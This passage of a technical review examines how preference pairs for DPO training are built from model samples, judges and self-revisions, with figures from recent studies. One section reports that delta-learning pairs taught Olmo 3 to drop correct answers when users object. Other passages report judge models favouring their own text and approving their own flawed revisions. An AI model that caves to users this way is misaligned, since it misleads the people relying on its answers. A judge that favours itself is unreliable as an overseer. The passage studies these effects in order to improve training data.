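Suppose one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, and 90% of the chosen responses have bold text while 40% of the rejected ones do. Picking the response with bold text, and guessing at random when both or neither have it, would identify the chosen response 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this figure. In a pool where any model's response can be chosen or rejected, the differences between models tend to cancel, unless the feature is correlated with quality.

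Curci and colleagues derive the formula for responses written independently, but it also holds for revisions. Pairs in which both responses or neither have the feature add nothing beyond a coin toss. The share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, minus the share in which only the rejected one does, is always $p_c - p_r$. A reviser that copies most of the draft's formatting keeps $p_c$ close to $p_r$, whereas when GPT-4-turbo answers from scratch, every chosen response is in its own style. That would explain why revision worked where the stronger answers failed, and why off-policy selection worked despite its low word overlap. This is a conjecture, because D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't measure such features and Curci and colleagues didn't test revised pairs.

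On this view, delta learning should work best when the two models write alike, as models from one family might. Curci and colleagues found that models from one family can still differ too much. They took the judged preference data for OLMo 2 1B, replaced its responses with those of a larger and a smaller model from one family, and trained several small models on the result. The original judged data raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT by 4.8 points, while the single-family data lowered it by 0.1 points on average across the model pairs tested. On grade-school math problems, a simple classifier that used only formatting could separate chosen from rejected responses fairly well for one pair of models and perfectly for another.

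Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, gave better averages than single pairs for three of four trained models. For Gemma2-2B, the gain grew from 0.8 points to 2.0. All the gains were still well below those from judged data. The researchers didn't change the formatting itself and retrain, so the evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect.

The two papers' results for single-family pairs contradict each other. In the delta-learning experiments, these pairs raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's average from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly more than that model's own judged data did. Curci and colleagues trained only one OLMo model, with 1 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, and their teachers were Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models instead of Qwen 2.5. Either difference could matter. In their Qwen and Gemma pairs, the chosen response was longer more than 80% of the time, while in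 the best delta-learning dataset it was 67 tokens shorter on average. But length can't fully explain the contradiction, because OLMo pairs without that length bias also did poorly.

### Delta learning in Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers used delta learning for nearly half of their pairs, which they labeled by model size. The chosen responses in these pairs weren't weak, since they came from Qwen3-32B, which is far larger than the 7-billion-parameter model being trained. *Olmo 3* also reports that the best number of pairs depends on the task and that some skills peak earlier in training than others.

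These pairs were also the main source of the sycophantic agreement that Olmo 3 learned during DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures how often a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone raised it to 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's responses became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

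The pairs contained no examples of a model giving in to a user in this way. The signal came from a difference between the two models that wrote the responses, as Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs didn't help, which suggests that small traces of the difference are spread over the whole dataset.

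Six other preference losses, including both versions of APO, raised the rate at least as much as DPO. Training only to imitate the chosen responses had less than half the effect. A separate reviser also writes only the chosen responses, so the trained model could pick up the reviser's habits in the same way, but the experiments didn't include revised pairs.

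## How often the chosen response is in fact better

When a judge picks the chosen response, the label is wrong if the judge preferred the worse sample. Revision counts the rewrite as chosen by default, so the label is wrong whenever the rewrite is no better than the draft. Researchers have measured how much the order, length and style of responses affect judges' choices. A reviser may instead add an error, remove something correct or leave the original fault in place.

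### When a judge prefers the worse sample

*BayesJudge* (2026) had three judges compare pairs of summaries from the SummEval benchmark in both orders. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the verdict depended on the order.

| Judge | Order-dependent | Picked the first both times | Picked the second both times | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
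| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

These counts show how much judges differ, though they aren't error rates. All three leaned towards the second summary, whereas *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges tended to prefer the first. A developer therefore can't assume which position a judge will favour.

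Suppose a judge's verdict depends on the order of the two responses in 20% of pairs. If a developer asks the judge once per pair, in random order, half of those pairs, or 10% of the dataset, get the wrong label. Asking in both orders and dropping the pairs where the verdicts disagree removes these errors, along with 20% of the dataset.

Swapping the order of the two answers doesn't correct a judge's preference for longer ones. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight judges with people who had voted on the same pairs of answers to scientific questions. They estimated how much each feature of an answer changed its chance of winning, with the other measured features held fixed. On the 169 pairs from the ResearchQA dataset, a one-standard-deviation increase in relative length raised that chance by 9.1 points for Llama 3.3, 11.2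 for Gemma 3, 5.9 for Qwen3 and 21.4 for human voters. On the 12,249 pairs from SciArena, people showed no reliable preference for length, but Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers.

A judge's preference for length thus produces wrong labels only where people don't share it. Telling the judges not to favour length barely helped, changing at most 3% of their decisions. The fourth judge, Skywork-Critic, had no significant preference for length on either dataset, possibly because it was the only one of the four trained specifically to judge.

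The judges also reacted to citations they couldn't check. Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair but not its text. Wrong past years, future years and scrambled titles each made the judges less likely to choose that answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Penalizing false references is reasonable, but every judge penalized wrong past years more than future years, even though future years are obviously impossible. People marked answers down by 10.1 points for a one-standard-deviation increase in mismatch between the citations in the text and the reference list, but none of the judges showed a comparable effect.

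Finally, a judge may favour text that resembles its own. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that this preference may extend to any text the judge finds predictable, whoever wrote it. Self-preference is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model's own text may simply be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the ranks that different judges give the same response.

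When one model wrote both responses, self-preference should favour neither. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* makes this argument for an evaluation in which GPT-5.1 both wrote and judged the answers. The argument also applies to pairs sampled entirely from the target model, but not to UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored responses from a pool that included its own.

### When a revision is no better than the draft

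Benchmarks with known answers show how often a revision is better than the original answer. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Tianzhu Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models answer questions and then revise their answers without outside information. The tests were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

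Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found better results with five newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* Revision improved the models' average performance on every benchmark. It helped most on SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

The table shows results by model. The figures for Llama and Olmo come from Zhang, and those for Mistral and Claude from Stav and colleagues. The last column, calculated from their figures, covers only the questions where revision changed whether the answer was right.

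| Model and task | Wrong answer became right | Right answer became wrong | Share of changes for the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 32.5% | 2.1% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 28.9% | 3.3% | 90% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 2.9% | 1.2% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert exam questions | 11.0% | 8.5% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 12.8% | 13.3% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 3.7% | 4.9% | 43% |

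If a developer labeled every revision as chosen, the last column would show the share of correct labels among pairs with one right and one wrong answer. That share ranges from nearly all to less than half.

One reason for the wide range is how good the drafts are. Let $A$ be the share of drafts that are right, $R$ the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs and $H$ the share of right drafts that it spoils. Among the pairs where correctness changes, the share with the right label is

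$$\frac{(1 - A)\,R}{(1 - A)\,R + A\,H}.$$

More than half of the labels are correct only if $A$ is below $R/(R + H)$. For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, $R$ was 35% and $H$ was 5.4%, so the limit was 87%. The model's drafts were right 89% of the time, so revision spoiled more right answers than it fixed wrong ones. With the same $R$ and $H$ but only 60% of drafts right, 81% of the labels would be correct. Unchecked self-revision is therefore least reliable on tasks that the target model already does well.

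The wording of the instruction also affects whether a revision is better than the original. Zhang tried five revision prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it the least, while stronger encouragement to change the answer changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. A pipeline that always asks for an improved version has the same weakness, because the original may not need improving. Jiang and colleagues reduced this risk by letting GPT-4 decline to revise responses that were already good enough.

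A reviser can also fail because it doesn't find the fault. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems, each with a checklist of about ten requirements, and counted an answer as a success only if it met every requirement. Over five turns in which the models could revise without guidance, success rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3%, but it reached 75.8% when it was shown the checklist without being told how to meet the requirements. It could fix most of the faults but hadn't found them on its own. Some revisions may have improved answers that still didn't meet every requirement, and these wouldn't count as successes.

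Models sometimes make an answer worse when they revise it, even with a stated criterion. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) asked models to evaluate and rewrite each answer according to a single criterion. GPT-5 then scored the original and the revision on that criterion. Mistral-7B improved 56.7% of answers and made 27.4% worse. Du and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter model, trained for the task, improved 73.2%, left 20.1% at the same score and made 6.7% worse. These figures don't show whether the revisions got worse in other respects.

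Du and colleagues also found that written criticism helped a smaller, 4-billion-parameter reviser. The reviser improved 73.5% of answers when its training examples included both a reason for the score and a suggested change, but 62.4% when they included only the rewritten answer. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that critiques were more useful to smaller models.

Most of these experiments tested models that revised their own work. A reviser with more knowledge than the target model, such as GPT-4-turbo in CLAIR, should repair more errors and introduce fewer, so these failure rates don't apply directly to it.

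### Repeated emojis in *Constitution or Collapse?*

Flawed revisions can damage a model even when developers don't use them as preference pairs. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Xue Zhang, 2025) repeated the Constitutional AI procedure with Llama 3-8B, which is much smaller than the original work's 52-billion-parameter model. In the supervised stage, Zhang trained the model to imitate about 10,000 of its own revised answers to harmful questions.

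The preference pairs came afterwards and did not contain these revisions. The newly trained model answered each harmful question twice, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer according to a written principle. Zhang dropped the roughly 3% of cases in which GPT-4o made no choice and used about 5,000 of the remaining pairs for DPO.

The final model was safer, as attempts to elicit harmful answers succeeded 42% of the time, down from 71%. Its average score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, fell from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because it did worse on follow-up questions. It also ended some answers in a loop, repeatedly thanking the user, offering more help and wishing them a great day.

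Zhang traced the loops to the supervised stage. Many of the revisions contained repeated emojis, and according to Zhang, the model learned to repeat emojis and then generalized to repeating whole sentences. This is plausible, but Zhang didn't retrain the model on cleaned revisions to confirm it. DPO could also have made the repetition worse.

The loops are therefore evidence about training on unchecked revisions, not about revision-based pairs. They also show that choosing between two samples doesn't discourage a bad habit that appears in both. A simple filter for repeated characters would have caught the emojis before training.

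### Letting a judge accept or refuse each revision

A developer can combine the two methods by having a judge compare each revision with its original. Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Refine-n-Judge*, made this comparison part of a loop, with one model, such as Llama 3.3-70B, in both roles:

1. The model writes feedback on the current answer.
2. It rewrites the answer using that feedback.
3. It compares the two versions for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance.
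4. If it prefers the new version, that version becomes the current answer and the loop repeats. Otherwise the loop ends and the old version stands. The limit is ten rounds.

The pipeline alternates which version the judge sees first, the old or the new, which is essential when every pair contains a revision. If the revision always came second, a judge that favours the second response, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did, would approve nearly every revision.

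The result is a chain of answers, each of which the judge preferred to the one before. To see whether the judge was necessary, Cayir and colleagues ran the same loop without it. GPT-4 showed no preference between the two methods after only one or two rounds, but preferred the judged version up to 72.5% of the time as the number of rounds grew. The fifth revision beat the second in 81% of comparisons when the loop included the judge, but in only 33% when it didn't.

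Cayir and colleagues also compared the loop with selection, in which the same model wrote ten fresh answers to each query and picked the best using a separate prompt. The loop ran for 3.4 rounds on average, and GPT-4 preferred its final answer to the selected one in 98.4% of comparisons. That rate measures how consistently GPT-4 preferred the refined answers, but not how strongly. It also depends on a single judge, which may have favored some feature that the loop adds to every answer.

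The other comparisons used one fresh answer instead of the best of ten. GPT-4 preferred the refined answer 87.3% of the time on UltraChat, 84.8% on OpenAssistant and 89.0% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On a fourth task, finding the acronym for a title, the researchers could check the answers. The fresh answer was right 74.8% of the time and the refined answer 81.2%. Taking the first letter of each word gave the right answer 62.4% of the time.

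A rise from 74.8% to 81.2% removes about a quarter of the errors, which is useful but much less dramatic than the preference rates. The study doesn't report how the best of ten did on the acronym task, so it doesn't show that refinement beats selection on a task with checkable answers.

The judge's verdicts became less reliable as the chain of revisions went on. Cayir and colleagues repeated each comparison ten times with the positions randomized. The judge repeated its original verdict every time for the first revision, but only about 80% of the time by the fourth. Agreement was close to 50% when it compared the last accepted answer with the one it had rejected, so the decision to stop was almost random. Pairs of neighbouring answers near the end of a chain would therefore have doubtful labels. Pairing the first answer with the last accepted one should give much more reliable labels.

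Cayir and colleagues trained Llama models only to imitate the final answers, using prompts from the Tülu dataset. The 8-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 37.5% after training on refined answers and 34.8% after training on the original ones. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 54.3% and 51.7%, although the paper's text gives 53.0% for the refined version. The results support refinement as a way to produce better text, but the study didn't test whether the chains make good preference pairs.

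### Mistakes that pass the check

A judge catches a reviser's mistake only if it can recognize the mistake. So a model that both revises and judges will tend to approve its own errors, as in self-rewarding training.

Suppose 75% of revisions are improvements. A judge that is right 85% of the time, whichever version is better, accepts 67.5% of the revisions, and 94% of those it accepts are improvements. Now suppose the judge shares the reviser's preferences. It still accepts 85% of the improvements, but it also accepts 75% of the bad revisions. Then 77% of the accepted revisions are improvements, only slightly more than the 75% without a judge.

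When the judge rejects a revision, discarding the pair is safer than swapping its labels. For the judge that is right 85% of the time, the original is better in only 65% of the rejected cases, because most of the revisions were improvements to begin with.

SPaR's refiner had this problem, accepting more of its own revisions than GPT-4o did. *Refine-n-Judge* may show a trace of it too. Four judges compared models trained on refined answers with models trained on the originals. At 8 billion parameters, the refined version won 69.3% of the time with Llama 3.3-70B as judge, and between 61.6% and 64.2% with GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. For the larger model, it won 72.1% of the time with Llama and between 68.5% and 70.9% with the others. Its win rate was highest with Llama at both sizes, but all four judges preferred it, so its advantage isn't just Llama's preference for its own style.

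Using a judge from another developer helps only if the two models have different preferences, and many models may share the same idea of a good answer. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked models from four families to write answers that would attract different levels of engagement online, then compared these with 1.17 million real answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. To attract more engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Real answers with more explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer votes, while those with more emotional appeal and memorable expression tended to get more. The study measured what models write, not how they judge, and votes don't measure truth. But the results suggest how a reviser could keep adding explanation and a judge from another family could keep approving it.

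Outside information is a stronger check. A program can run code or count words, and Direct Principle Feedback's filter could detect a forbidden topic without relying on a model's judgment. For facts, Hou and colleagues recommend giving judges access to the cited documents. Cayir and colleagues suggest having several judges vote near the end of a chain. This would reduce random errors but not errors the judges share.

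### Model calls per usable pair

The example below compares the two methods for 1,000 prompts. It assumes that the judge's verdict depends on the order of the samples in 20% of comparisons, that 75% of revisions are improvements, and that the judge's verdicts are right 85% of the time after it has seen both orders. These three rates are invented. The example also assumes that 90% of revisions pass basic filters for format and length, which is close to the rate in CLAIR, and that the reviser writes any critique in the same call as the revision.

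| Method | Calls | Usable pairs | Calls per usable pair | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples, judged in both orders | 4,000 | 800 | 5.0 | 85% |
| Draft and revision, no check | 2,000 | 900 | 2.2 | 75% |
| Draft and revision, judged in both orders | 3,800 | 608 | 6.3 | 94% |

Selection requires 2,000 calls for samples and 2,000 for verdicts. Revision with a check requires 1,000 calls for drafts, 1,000 for revisions, and 1,800 for verdicts, two on each of the 900 revisions that pass the filters.

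Unchecked revision needs the fewest calls per correct pair. Every 1,000 calls yield about 338 correct pairs and 113 wrong ones, compared with 151 correct and 9 wrong for checked revision. Checking therefore cuts the number of correct pairs by more than half and the number of wrong ones by over 90%. It is more worthwhile when the wrong revisions share a fault, like the repeated emojis, because a consistent error doesn't average out in a larger dataset.

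Calls also differ in price. A revision is longer than a verdict and often comes from a more expensive model than the one that wrote the draft. Choosing between the target model's own samples requires the expensive model only for verdicts, so it may cost less than unchecked revision even if it takes twice as many calls.

The full *Refine-n-Judge* loop takes more calls than a single checked revision. Each round takes three calls, for the feedback, the rewrite and the verdict. With the first answer, an average of 3.4 rounds comes to 11.2 calls, or 14.2 if the average leaves out the final refused round. Choosing the best of ten answers takes 11 calls, ten to write them and one to choose. The loop that GPT-4 strongly preferred therefore used a similar or moderately higher number of calls, but its steps must run in sequence, while the ten answers can be written at the same time.
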